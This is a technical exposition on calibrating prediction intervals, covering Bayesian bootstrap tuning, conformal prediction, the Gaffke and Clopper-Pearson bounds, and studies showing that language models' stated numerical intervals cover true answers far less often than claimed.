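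Gibson acknowledges that the approximation can be misleading when the loss is far from quadratic or the model has more parameters than the data can determine, both of which are common in neural networks. The full Hessian of a large network also requires too much computation, so it is usually replaced by its diagonal or by blocks along the diagonal. This leaves out many of the ways parameters compensate for each other.

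### What the theorem guarantees

Gibson's Theorem 1 is about choosing c by its log-score on a validation set of m examples, drawn independently of the training data and from the same distribution as future inputs. As m grows, the validation log-score of the chosen c converges to its expected log-score on a new example, and the chosen c does as well as the best available value. For a finite grid of values, this follows from the law of large numbers. The theorem is a reasonable justification for tuning c, but it falls short of a coverage guarantee in several ways.

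One limitation is that the result holds only in the limit of large samples. For a fixed c, the validation score is correct on average at any sample size. But the analyst keeps the c with the highest score, and that score tends to be too high because it is the highest partly by chance. The theorem does not bound this effect for a validation set of 100 or 1,000 examples.

A larger gap would remain even with unlimited validation data, because the best log-score need not produce the right coverage. Suppose a model is almost exactly right on 70% of inputs and off by 10 in either direction on the other 30%. Its predictive distributions are normal, and tuning can set their standard deviation to any value. The log-score is highest when the variance equals the average squared error, which is 30, so the standard deviation is 5.5. A nominal 90% interval then extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 9.0,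 to either side, so it misses every error of 10 and coverage is 70%. Tuning the width for the best log-score doesn't correct this because the errors are not normally distributed.

In Gibson's paper, "calibrated" therefore means that the analyst has tuned the intervals. The word "conformal" in the title is also misleading, because the procedure never ranks scores and has no conformal threshold.

Tuning c by coverage could come closer to a guarantee. Suppose the validation set has 100 examples and the intervals only get wider as c falls. Each example then has a largest c at which its interval still contains the true answer. Choosing the largest c that covers at least 91 of the 100 examples amounts to split conformal prediction, with the validation set as the calibration set. Requiring 91 examples instead of 90 secures the usual marginal guarantee of 90% coverage. Because the intervals can only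 widen so far, there may be no c that covers 91 examples, in which case a valid method must return an infinite interval. Gibson's procedure includes neither the 91-example requirement nor this fallback.

*Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) presents a related method for tuning Bayesian intervals. The method adjusts a learning rate, which multiplies the loss in a Bayesian posterior and so controls its spread, much as c does. It draws Dirichlet(1, …, 1) weights to imitate new datasets, checks how often the resulting intervals contain the original estimate, and selects the learning rate that brings this share closest to the nominal level. It uses the original data throughout and aims to cover parameters instead of future outcomes. Sugasawa calls the justification heuristic and says that it provides no formal coverage guarantee for the selected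 rate. With several parameters, the method matches only their average coverage, so some intervals can be too narrow if others are too wide.

### Coverage in Gibson's experiments

Gibson's main experiment compared the tuned Bayesian bootstrap with a Bayesian neural network on ten standard mathematical functions that stand in for expensive computer simulations. The network has a prior over its parameters and predicts by sampling from the posterior. Both methods gave nominal 90% intervals.

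| Function | Coverage, tuned Bayesian bootstrap | Coverage, Bayesian neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Borehole | 0.975 | 0.750 |
| Ishigami | 0.725 | 0.875 |
| Branin | 0.800 | 0.850 |
| Hartmann3 | 0.775 | 0.800 |
| Friedman1 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| Friedman2 | 0.700 | 0.850 |
| Friedman3 | 0.975 | 0.875 |
| Forrester | 0.900 | 0.875 |
| CurrinExp | 0.850 | 0.925 |
| Park | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| Mean | 0.860 | 0.860 |

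Both methods have the same mean coverage, four points short of the target. But the tuned intervals are less consistent. Their coverage ranges from 0.70 to 0.975 and differs from 0.90 by 9 points on average, compared with 4.5 points for the neural network.

The paper's text gives a more favorable account than its table, describing the neural network's coverage as around 55% and the tuned method's as very close to the nominal level. The table contradicts both descriptions and is the better source because it gives a figure for every function.

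The prose also mentions 20 test points, but shares such as 0.725 and 0.975 require at least 40. With 40 independent points and true coverage of 90%, a result of 0.70 or lower would occur about four times in 10,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the worst case. The smaller shortfalls are harder to interpret because the standard deviation of measured coverage would be nearly 5 percentage points.

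The tuned method has a higher average log-score than the neural network, at −2.22 against −2.56. Gibson also reports that its log-score is consistently better, but it wins on only three of the ten functions. Without Borehole, where the neural network scored very badly, the neural network would have the higher average. A clearer benefit of the tuned method is its predictable running time, which was between 13 and 17 seconds for every function, while the neural network's ranged from 2 to 65.

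Two further tests compared the method with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network and measures how much its predictions vary. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the Bayesian bootstrap was less accurate than dropout (82.1% against 84.4%), but it had a better Brier score (0.298 against 0.312) and its uncertainty was somewhat better at identifying misclassified digits. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. Because it combines calibration with the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, a small improvement does not establish that the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies.

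The result on California house prices was worse. The Bayesian bootstrap's nominal 95% intervals contained 89.1% of the true prices, missing more than twice the allowed 5%, while dropout's contained 94.7%. The Bayesian bootstrap also had the lower log-score and took 375 seconds, compared with 45 for dropout. Gibson concludes that dropout is the better choice for this task, and suggests that changing parameters in this way may be too sensitive in a deep network, which has so many of them.

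The housing result is the most relevant to certification. Someone who trusted the nominal 95% would have been wrong about twice as often as expected, and the tuning procedure gave no bound on the size of the error.

### Adding a conformal step

A defender of the method can reply that the missing guarantee is easy to supply. The analyst takes the tuned intervals as a starting point, sets aside a fresh calibration set, and applies split conformal prediction. Deliu and Liseo describe a suitable nonconformity score for any Bayesian predictive distribution. Let L(x) and U(x) be the ends of the interval for input x. The score for a true answer y is

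max{L(x) − y, y − U(x)},

which is the distance by which y lies outside the interval, or a negative number if y lies inside. The analyst finds the conformal threshold q of these scores and reports the interval from L(x) − q to U(x) + q.

Suppose the tuned interval for a river runs from 400 to 460 kilometres, and the threshold computed from 100 fresh examples is 12. The corrected interval then runs from 388 to 472. A threshold of −5 would mean the original intervals were too wide, and the corrected one would run from 405 to 455. The rank argument applies to these scores as to any others, so under the usual assumptions the new intervals have both the marginal and the data-conditional guarantees of split conformal prediction.

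The examples have to be fresh because the analyst has already used the validation set to choose c. They don't have to be fresh if that choice is itself the conformal threshold. Otherwise, the procedure needs separate data for training, tuning and calibration, which is difficult when labelled examples are scarce.

Full conformal prediction avoids the splitting but needs many refits. Fong and Holmes found a way to do this with less computation for Bayesian models, which they call conformal Bayes. Each example's score is the probability density that the model assigns to its answer after learning from all n examples plus the new input with a candidate answer y. A high density means that the answer fits well. The candidate stays in the interval unless its density ranks among the lowest, with the cutoff set by α.

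To avoid refitting, the method first samples a few thousand parameter values from the posterior for the original n examples. Adding the candidate changes how plausible each parameter value is, in proportion to the density that it gives to y, so the method can reweight the same sample for every candidate. On the diabetes data, sampling took about 20 seconds and computing the intervals took less than a second, whereas refitting a standard non-Bayesian regression for every candidate and test patient would have taken 17 minutes.

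The conformal step corrected the coverage when the model was wrong. With the prior that had reduced the coverage of nominal 80% Bayesian intervals to 56.3%, conformal Bayes covered 80.9% of test patients, using intervals 64% wider than the Bayesian ones. With the reasonable prior, the conformal intervals had the same average width as with the first prior and were only slightly wider than the Bayesian ones.

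The correction can also lower coverage. In a dataset of 569 breast tumours, nominal 80% Bayesian sets contained the right diagnosis 99.0% of the time. Conformal Bayes reduced this to 81.2%, partly by returning empty sets, so the average set contained only 0.81 diagnoses. An empty set is certain to be wrong, so a doctor would learn little from knowing that the procedure has 80% coverage.

The conformal Bayes guarantee is exact only if the posterior sample is good enough, and the reweighting can become unreliable when one new example would greatly change the fit. Because the method is a form of full conformal prediction, its guarantee is also only marginal, not data-conditional.

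In both versions of the reply, the coverage comes from exchangeability and ranking, not from the model or the prior. In simulations by Deliu and Liseo with a binomial model, ordinary Bayesian intervals lost coverage when the prior was strong and wrong, while conformal intervals kept coverage above the nominal 90% but became wider. *CBMA* (Bhagwat, Jiang and Kong, 2025) extends conformal Bayes to several competing models by averaging their scores, with more weight on the models that fit the data better. The average is still a valid score because it treats the n examples and the new one alike. If one of the candidate models is correct, the prediction sets approach the smallest possible size as the data accumulate. Otherwise they may be larger than necessary, but the coverage guarantee still holds.

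So the reply succeeds, but it leaves the Bayesian bootstrap with a smaller role than certification. An analyst with a fresh calibration set could apply the same step to dropout, or to a model with no measure of uncertainty at all, and get the same guarantee. The reason to use Gibson's intervals would be to get final intervals that are narrower, or whose width varies sensibly from input to input.

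Whether they do depends on the source of the errors. The random weights show where the fitted prediction is unstable, for example because the training set contained few similar inputs, but they show much less about where the outcomes are noisy. A region with plentiful but noisy data can have a very stable prediction and large errors, and a conformal step that adds the same q everywhere will not correct this mismatch. In Fong and Holmes's simulation with five groups, conformal Bayes ranked the scores separately within each group, so it could adjust each group's intervals by a different amount. It doubled their width in the noisiest group, which raised coverage there from 52.2% to 81.2%, and cut their width by two-thirds in the least noisy group.

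## Adding a worst-case outcome to the Bayesian bootstrap

The Bayesian bootstrap can give a valid upper bound on a model's error rate if the analyst adds one imaginary worst-case outcome to the sample. When answers are either right or wrong, this bound is exactly the Clopper-Pearson bound. A proof from July 2026 extends the guarantee to losses that can take values in between.

### A sample without errors

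Suppose a model answers 50 questions with a stated confidence of 98% and gets them all right. Every draw of the Bayesian bootstrap then has an error rate of zero, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0. But if the model is calibrated, its true error rate is 2%, and it gets all 50 right with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. In those cases, an examiner using this method would be wrongly certain that the model never makes mistakes.

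With k errors in n trials, the error rate in each draw is the total weight on k of the n examples, which follows a Beta(k, n − k) distribution. When k is zero, every draw gives an error rate of zero, so the upper limit is also zero. This problem is worst for very reliable models. If the true error rate is 0.1%, a sample of 50 contains no errors 95% of the time, so a nominal 95% upper limit is wrong 95% of the time.

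No valid method can return an upper bound of zero for such a sample. *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (Learned-Miller and Thomas, 2019) gives the example of four tosses of a fair coin, scored 0 or 1. All four come up 0 with probability 6.25%, which is more than 5%, so a valid 95% upper bound on the mean must be at least 0.5 for a sample of four zeros. By the same reasoning, if the error rate is below 5.8%, the chance of no errors in the 50 questions is more than 5%, so a valid 95% upper bound must be at least 5.8%.

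### The bound from sorted losses

Snell and Griffiths derive a bound that meets this requirement. AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!* (2025) lists their paper as one of the six outstanding papers. They work with a general loss, which can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or a graded quantity such as the share of side effects missing from a list.

The derivation starts from the quantile function K(t). A share t of all cases have a loss of K(t) or less. For example, if K(0.9) is 40 kilometres, 90% of the errors are 40 kilometres or less. The expected loss is the area under K(t) between t = 0 and t = 1.

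Now sort the n losses in the calibration set from smallest to largest, as ℓ₍₁₎, …, ℓ₍ₙ₎. Each is the height of a point on the curve. Its horizontal position, the share of all possible losses at or below it, is unknown. But the curve never falls, so between two neighbouring points it can be no higher than the right-hand one. Beyond the last point it can be no higher than B, the largest possible loss. Writing u₁, …, uₙ₊₁ for the gaps between neighbouring positions, with 0 and 1 as the outer ends,

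expected loss ≤ u₁ℓ₍₁₎ + … + uₙℓ₍ₙ₎ + uₙ₊₁B.

The gaps are unknown, but their distribution is not. Like the conformal scores, i.i.d. losses with a continuous distribution have positions that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The n + 1 gaps between them therefore follow a Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution, whatever the distribution of the losses. Snell and Griffiths put random weights U₁, …, Uₙ₊₁ with this distribution in place of the gaps:

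L⁺ = U₁ℓ₍₁₎ + … + Uₙℓ₍ₙ₎ + Uₙ₊₁B.

When losses can be tied, the gaps no longer follow this distribution exactly, but the same weights still give a conservative bound. The upper bound on the expected loss is the 95% quantile of L⁺.

In practice this is Rubin's method with one more data point. Take the four river errors of 10, 20, 30 and 60 kilometres, and suppose that any error above 100 kilometres counts as 100, so B = 100. To the earlier exponential draws of 0.5, 1.5, 0.2 and 1.8, add a fifth of 1.0 for the worst case. Dividing by the total of 5 gives weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.2, and

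L⁺ = 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.04 × 30 + 0.36 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 49.8 km,

compared with 37.25 km without the extra point. Over all draws, the 95% upper bound on the average error rises from 46 to 68 kilometres.

### What the mean of L⁺ leaves out

Each of the n + 1 weights has mean 1/(n + 1), so the mean of L⁺ is

(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ + B) / (n + 1).

Conformal risk control keeps this quantity at or below α. Split conformal prediction is the case where a miss has loss 1. If the threshold is the k-th smallest score, n − k calibration examples miss, and the mean of L⁺ is 1 − k/(n + 1). With 100 examples and α = 0.1, the smallest k that keeps the mean at or below α is 91, as before.

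Both conformal methods therefore use only the mean of L⁺. Snell and Griffiths use the whole distribution, choosing the least cautious setting λ for which L⁺ is at most α with probability 1 − δ. This aims at a data-conditional guarantee instead of a marginal one. For coverage, the rule gives the same result as the Beta distribution of realised coverage. With 100 examples and δ = 0.05, both select the 96th smallest score.

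The gain over conformal risk control comes when losses are graded. Suppose a model lists the side effects of 100 drugs and omits 9% of them on average. This could happen because every list omits exactly 9%, or because nine lists omit everything and the other 91 are complete. The mean of L⁺ is 9.9% in both cases, so conformal risk control with α = 0.1 accepts both. The 95% quantile is 11.7% in the first case and about 15% in the second. It is higher in the second because the average depends on a few very bad lists and could easily have come out lower by luck.

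### The Clopper-Pearson bound

Suppose each answer is right or wrong, with k errors in n trials and B = 1. L⁺ is the total weight on the k errors and the imaginary error, so it follows a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. The plain Bayesian bootstrap gives Beta(k, n − k).

To see why the upper quantile is the Clopper-Pearson bound, draw n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The (k + 1)-th smallest follows the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. It is greater than r exactly when at most k of the numbers are r or less, and each number is r or less with probability r. Therefore

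P(L⁺ > r) = P(at most k errors in n trials when the error rate is r).

The upper quantile at level 1 − δ is the value of r that makes the left side equal to δ. The Clopper-Pearson bound is the r that makes the right side equal to δ. Written out, this U solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (n choose i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ.

With no errors, only the first term remains, so (1 − U)ⁿ = δ and U = 1 − δ^(1/n). For 50 correct answers and δ = 0.05, the bound is 5.8%, the lowest any valid method could return.

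| Errors | Trials | 95% bound, plain Bayesian bootstrap | 95% bound with the added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.9% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 6.2% | 6.3% |

The added error matters most when real errors are rare. The plain method always gives the bound that the corrected method would give with one error deleted from the sample, so the two nearly agree on 50 errors in 1,000 but differ a lot on one error in 50.

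A lower limit on the error rate works the same way, but with an imaginary right answer instead of the imaginary error, so the distribution is Beta(k, n − k + 1). The two limits of a Clopper-Pearson interval therefore come from different distributions.

### How Bayesian the bound is

For 50 right answers, the bound is 5.8% whether "95%" describes the procedure or a degree of belief about this model's error rate.

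The Bayesian reading gives exactly this answer only with a peculiar prior. Updating a Beta(a, b) prior on k errors in n trials produces Beta(a + k, b + n − k), which matches this answer only if a = 1 and b = 0. This is like starting with one imaginary error and no imaginary right answers. The prior is very pessimistic, with a density proportional to 1/(1 − r), and it isn't a true probability distribution because that density integrates to infinity.

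Snell and Griffiths make a stronger claim, that L⁺ bounds the posterior expected loss for any prior consistent with the data. This cannot be right for priors in the ordinary sense. Suppose an analyst, from experience with similar models, gives 99% probability to an error rate of 10% and 1% to an error rate of 1%. After 50 right answers, the probability that the rate is 10% is still 46% by Bayes' rule, so the analyst can't be 95% sure that it is below 5.8%. Spreading a little prior probability over all the other possible rates would barely change this.

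The problem is that the proof keeps the Dirichlet distribution for the gaps after the losses are known, whatever the prior. That distribution is correct before anyone looks at the losses, but an analyst with a prior learns something about the positions from the losses. For example, an analyst who already believes that large losses are common will place a loss of 0.2 low on the curve.

Ronald Fisher did something similar in the 1930s and called it fiducial inference. In *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) place conformal prediction in that tradition. They discuss a rule that gives the next observation an equal chance of falling in each of the n + 1 gaps formed by the n past ones. L⁺ also weights the gaps equally on average. Building on earlier critiques of the rule, they show that no ordinary joint distribution for an infinite exchangeable sequence can produce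 these probabilities at every step. They consider conformal guarantees suitable for a final check on a system, but not as beliefs to keep updating.

A certificate needs only the frequentist guarantee, not the Bayesian interpretation. The Clopper-Pearson bound has always had this guarantee for right-or-wrong answers, but establishing it for graded losses took much longer.

### The proof for graded losses

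The frequentist guarantee still requires a proof that the quantile computed from independent weights is high enough in 95% of samples. In the derivation of L⁺, the inequality for the expected loss uses the true gaps that belong to the observed losses. These gaps have a Dirichlet distribution, but the analyst does not know them and draws new ones independently of the losses. In real samples the gaps and losses are related, because a sample with unusually low losses tends to have a large final gap. The derivation therefore does not prove the guarantee, although Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, conclude that it does, remarking that for i.i.d. data the construction gets valid risk control "for free".

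Norbert Gaffke conjectured in 2005 that a test he proposed rejects the true value with probability at most δ. Applied to bounded losses, the test rejects an expected loss of m if the probability that L⁺ is at least m is δ or less. The upper bound on the expected loss is the value of m at which rejection begins, which is the 1 − δ quantile of L⁺.

For a sample of one, the conjecture follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can be many times larger than its mean. It is much harder to prove for larger samples. Learned-Miller and Thomas arrived at the same bound independently and proved it for losses that take only two values, one of which is the maximum. For other losses, they supported it with simulations. In *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021) still listed Gaffke's bound as unproved, and they proved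 a different family of bounds.

In July 2026, *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables* (Vlassis and Thomas, 2026) proved in full that Gaffke's test is valid for every sample size if the observations are independent. Later that month, *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) stated the consequence for bounded data. For i.i.d. values between 0 and 1, the bound is at least the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. This bound is the same quantile of L⁺ that Snell and Griffiths use, with B = 1. Their method therefore has a frequentist guarantee for graded losses, though nobody had proved it when their paper appeared.

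That guarantee is for a fixed setting λ, but Snell and Griffiths use the data to choose λ. The guarantee still holds because the loss never rises as λ increases. The expected loss therefore exceeds α below some threshold value of λ, and the rule fails only if it chooses a λ below that threshold. That requires the bound at some fixed setting just below the threshold to be too low, which has probability at most δ.

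The proof requires the observations to be independent, as does the proof of the Clopper-Pearson bound, and Ming and colleagues note that the theorem does not cover weaker conditions. The observations need not have identical distributions, but the conclusion is weaker when they don't. Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026), in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound*, show that a lower bound then applies to the largest of the individual means. Correspondingly, an upper bound on losses applies to the smallest of the expected losses. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, the theorem guarantees only that the bound is above the expected loss on the easy ones.

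### The width of the bound

Any method can achieve validity by returning very wide intervals, so the guarantee is useful only if the bound is reasonably tight. *Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) compared two-sided 95% intervals for losses that can be 0, ½ or 1. It computed each method's coverage exactly for 3,321 distributions and recorded the lowest value.

| Method | Lowest coverage, n = 10 | Lowest coverage, n = 30 | Average width, n = 10 | Average width, n = 30 |
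|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 96.3% | 95.4% | 0.472 | 0.268 |
| Anderson | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.648 | 0.426 |
| Hoeffding | 99.2% | 99.1% | 0.728 | 0.470 |
| Student's t | 11.8% | 31.4% | 0.451 | 0.251 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 0% | 0% | 0.377 | 0.234 |

Anderson's and Hoeffding's intervals are older methods with guaranteed coverage. Gaffke's interval is 27% narrower than Anderson's with 10 observations and 37% narrower with 30. It is only 5% to 7% wider than Student's t interval, which has no coverage guarantee and has very poor coverage for some distributions.

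The Bayesian interval in the last row also adds imaginary data, half an observation of each possible value. But if the true loss is always 0, these imaginary observations keep the lower limit above 0, so the interval never contains 0. Gaffke's method avoids this by using a different imaginary observation for each limit.

Ming and colleagues proved that the interval becomes as narrow as the usual normal approximation in large samples. They also proved that, for two or more observations, another valid procedure is never wider and is sometimes narrower. But for more than two observations, their improvement changes the test only in exceptional cases, and they haven't obtained a generally useful tighter interval from it. Bissias and Learned-Miller's result helps explain why improvement is difficult. No valid bound that ranks all possible samples in the same order as the existing bound can be tighter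 on any sample.

The bound is easy to compute. Snell and Griffiths simulated 1,000 sets of weights for each bound, while Abraham's software calculates the limits to high precision in under a millisecond for samples of any size.

### Snell and Griffiths's experiments

Snell and Griffiths tested how often their rule chooses a setting whose expected loss is above the target, with δ = 0.05 and 10,000 trials in each experiment. In the first experiment, they generated the data so they would know the true expected loss. Each example consisted of four random numbers between 0 and 1, and its loss was the share of them above λ. The expected loss is 1 − λ, so with a target of α = 0.4, choosing any λ below 0.6 counts as a failure. Each calibration set had only 10 examples.

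Conformal risk control failed in 20.92% of the trials. Its marginal guarantee still held, since the expected loss averaged 0.336 over all calibration sets.

The new rule failed in only 0.11% of trials, far below the permitted 5%, but it was so cautious that its average expected loss was 0.176, less than half of what the target allows. Much of this caution comes from the small sample. With 10 examples, the imaginary worst case has an average weight of 1/11, and its weight exceeds 26% in 5% of draws, so the 95% bound would be 26% even if all 10 losses were zero.

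The second experiment used MS-COCO, a collection of photographs labelled with the objects they contain. The model lists the objects in each photograph, and the loss is the share of objects that the list misses. Snell and Griffiths repeatedly split the photographs into 1,000 for calibration and 3,952 for testing. They also included an earlier method, risk-controlling prediction sets, which here used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the expected loss.

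| Method | Splits above the target loss | Average number of objects listed |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| Snell and Griffiths | 5.11% | 3.04 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | 0.0% | 3.57 |

Moving from a marginal to a data-conditional guarantee made the lists only about 4% longer and reduced the share of splits above the target from 44% to 5%. Hoeffding's inequality lengthened the lists much more because it adds the same margin however much the losses vary. With 1,000 examples, a maximum loss of 1 and δ = 0.05, that margin is 3.9 percentage points.

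The 5.11% figure is slightly over the permitted 5%, but it is weak evidence against the bound. The loss on a finite test set can exceed the target by chance. The splits reuse the same photographs, so they are not 10,000 independent trials. The comparison with the first experiment is more informative. With 1,000 examples instead of 10, nearly all of the excess caution disappears, as the large-sample result of Ming and colleagues would suggest.

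### The maximum loss and i.i.d. deployment

Snell and Griffiths state two assumptions and say that the guarantee no longer holds if either fails. The first is that losses have a known maximum B. Error rates and the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome satisfy this, since neither can exceed 1. But the logarithmic score has no maximum, because a model that gives probability zero to what happens incurs an infinite loss.

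Phan and colleagues point out that a useful upper bound on a mean always requires some assumption, such as a known range or a finite variance. Without one, a loss could be too rare to appear in the sample but large enough to dominate the mean.

When the loss has no natural maximum, the analyst has to impose a cap, and the choice of cap strongly affects the bound in small samples. In the river example, raising the cap from 100 to 200 kilometres raises the 95% bound on the average error from 68 to 120 kilometres, even though the four observed errors are the same. With 1,000 examples, the same change would raise the mean of L⁺ by only 0.1 kilometres. A cap also changes what the bound describes, because an error of 900 kilometres counts the same as one at the cap.

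The second assumption is that the calibration and deployment data are i.i.d. Lou and Luo extend the construction to some cases where the two distributions differ, but the original version treats every example as an independent draw from the distribution the model will face. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions from 100 documents, L⁺ would still give a bound of 6.3%, although the independent evidence supports a bound no tighter than 10.2%.

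## Checking the intervals a model states for numerical answers

When a language model answers numerical questions with an interval and a probability, the probability can be tested by comparing it with how often the intervals contain the true value. Recent models have failed this test by wide margins. A conformal correction can produce intervals with the right coverage, but these are not the intervals the model stated.

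### Counting hits

Suppose a model gives 90% intervals for 1,000 independent questions with known answers. Each interval either contains the truth or misses it, so the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the miss rate also gives a lower bound on coverage. To certify coverage of at least 90% with δ = 0.05, the examiner needs at least 916 hits. A model whose true coverage is exactly 90% would reach that number less than 5% of the time. An examiner who wants calibrated models to pass therefore has to certify a level slightly below 90%. For example, 900 hits certify coverage of at least 88%.

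Showing that a model is badly overconfident takes far less data. If a model's 95% intervals had 95% coverage, they would miss the true answer on four or more of 20 questions only 1.6% of the time.

### Coverage in 2026 models

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on data-analysis tasks. Each task came with a story and a table of synthetic data, and many asked for the size of a causal effect with a 95% interval. The researchers knew the true effect because they had generated the data.

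The models' intervals contained the correct answer 39% of the time overall, and GPT-6 Astra's did 46% of the time. The 2,231 intervals are not independent trials, because the twelve models attempted the same few dozen tasks three times each. But coverage falls too far short of the stated confidence for this to matter much. Even if Astra's result were based on only 60 independent tasks, its true coverage would be estimated at below 60%.

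Coverage depended heavily on the quality of the data. It was 79% when the table recorded every relevant variable directly, and 29% when the models had to reconstruct some variables from very noisy measurements. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was reasonably close to the true value but the interval was too narrow. Half of these intervals needed to be at least 2.7 times as wide to include the true value.

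The models computed their intervals by writing and running code. Leban and colleagues examined the failed numerical tasks of eight leading models and found that 95% of the scripts computed a bootstrap interval or one based on the normal approximation. Successful runs used the same formulas about as often. These formulas measure sampling error and can easily leave out the error from reconstructing a badly measured variable. An interval reported as "95%" may therefore contain the true value less often than that, as can any interval computed from a wrong statistical model.

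Forecasting questions give a less extreme result. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked eleven models for 90% intervals on 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025. The models could search older articles before answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, at 79.1%, and GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%. If the questions are independent, GPT-5.4's true coverage is at most about 77.5%. When the prompt did not specify a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell to 68.2%.

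*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower coverage for eleven models asked about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true figure between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. More reasoning brought no consistent improvement. Coverage measured on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence about a model's intervals in general.

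### FermiEval and the missing tails

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of the conformal correction, but it used older and smaller models. It introduces FermiEval, a benchmark of 1,000 Science Olympiad questions that call for rough estimates, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are whole powers of ten (10¹³ for the pennies). The study used 500 questions for calibration and 500 for testing.

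On average, intervals with a stated probability of 99% contained the answer about 65% of the time. Asking for a higher probability made little difference. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained the answer 63% of the time at a stated probability of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation that they call the perception tunnel. They suppose that the model has inferred a reasonable distribution for the answer, but that each time someone asks, it works from a random slice containing only a share β of the probability. It then treats this slice as the whole distribution and cuts off α/2 at each end. If the full distribution is correct, the resulting coverage is

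β(1 − α),

which can never exceed β. With β = 0.65, coverage would be 58.5%, 61.8% and 64.4% at the three stated levels.

This is a hypothesis, and GPT-4o-mini's figures match it only roughly. With 500 test questions, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the figures fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the model gives much the same interval whatever confidence level the prompt specifies.

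The researchers built intervals from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible exponent as the first token of its answer. These intervals covered 85%, 89% and 90% of the answers, so the token probabilities reflected uncertainty that the stated intervals left out.

The hypothesis also predicts that intervals will scatter when someone repeats the question. Epstein and colleagues prove that one could then recover the correct endpoints by combining many answers, but they report no experiment testing this. Some errors in CausalDS do not fit this pattern. In one task the true effect was −0.121, but Claude Fable 5.1 gave an interval from about −0.048 to 0.013. All eight leading models missed the true effect in all three runs because measurement noise had pulled their estimates toward zero in the same way, so repeating the question would not have exposed the error.

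### Widening every interval by one amount

Epstein and colleagues corrected the intervals with split conformal prediction. They used the score that Deliu and Liseo describe for Bayesian intervals, which is how far the true answer lies outside the interval, measured here in powers of ten. For 95% coverage with 500 calibration questions, the threshold q is the 476th smallest score, and every new interval is extended by q at each end.

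Suppose q is 3 and a model states an interval from 10³ to 10⁵. The corrected interval runs from 10⁰ to 10⁸, so each end has moved by a factor of a thousand.

The interval score penalizes both width and misses, so it can test whether the extra width is justified. It equals the interval's width plus 2/α times the distance by which the interval misses the true answer, and lower scores are better. If the true answer in this example is 10⁸, the stated interval has a width of 2 and misses by 3, so at α = 0.05 it scores 2 + 40 × 3 = 122. The corrected interval scores 8. If the answer is 10⁴, the correction only adds width, and the score worsens from 2 to 8.

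After the correction, coverage was close to the requested level for all three commercial models. Their average interval scores also improved:

| Stated level | GPT-4o-mini's coverage before | GPT-4o-mini's score | Claude 3.5 Haiku's score | Grok 4 Fast's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 27.9 → 20.8 | 31.0 → 21.6 | 28.9 → 23.3 |
| 95% | 59% | 55.6 → 42.7 | 63.7 → 43.6 | 59.3 → 42.6 |
| 99% | 64% | 237.6 → 109.0 | 321.9 → 122.2 | 318.6 → 125.3 |

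The gains are largest at 99% because the penalty for a miss is five times as large there as at 95%. But the corrected scores are still poor. A model would score 109 if its intervals always contained the answer but were 109 powers of ten wide.

### What the correction certifies

The conformal guarantee applies only to the corrected interval, not to the one the model states. On 500 FermiEval test questions, GPT-4o-mini's "99%" intervals contained the correct answer 64% of the time, so their true coverage is at most about 68%. An examiner could therefore use the same experiment to certify the corrected intervals and to find that the model's own statements are false.

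A certificate for the corrected intervals also covers the model's stated intervals only when no widening was needed. Suppose an examiner has 1,000 calibration questions and sets the correction q to the 916th smallest score, to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage. Then q is zero or negative exactly when at least 916 of the stated intervals contain the truth, which is also what they need to pass the binomial test. If q is positive, the stated intervals do not pass, and only the widened ones are certified.

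The guarantee also doesn't depend on the stated probability. If an examiner asked a model for 50% intervals and applied the same procedure with α = 0.05, the corrected intervals would still have 95% coverage. The correction uses where the model places its intervals and how wide they are relative to one another, but not the model's claim about how often they contain the true answer.

A single q also doesn't show where the model was overconfident. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) gives an example from outside language models. A neural network's nominal 90% intervals for British electricity prices had 89.5% coverage, and a fixed conformal correction raised this to 91.2%. But when prices rose above £150 per megawatt-hour, coverage was 51.2% both before and after the correction. Grouping by the actual price exaggerates the problem somewhat, because forecasts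 tend to miss unexpectedly high prices. Even so, other forecasting methods in the same study did better on these price spikes.

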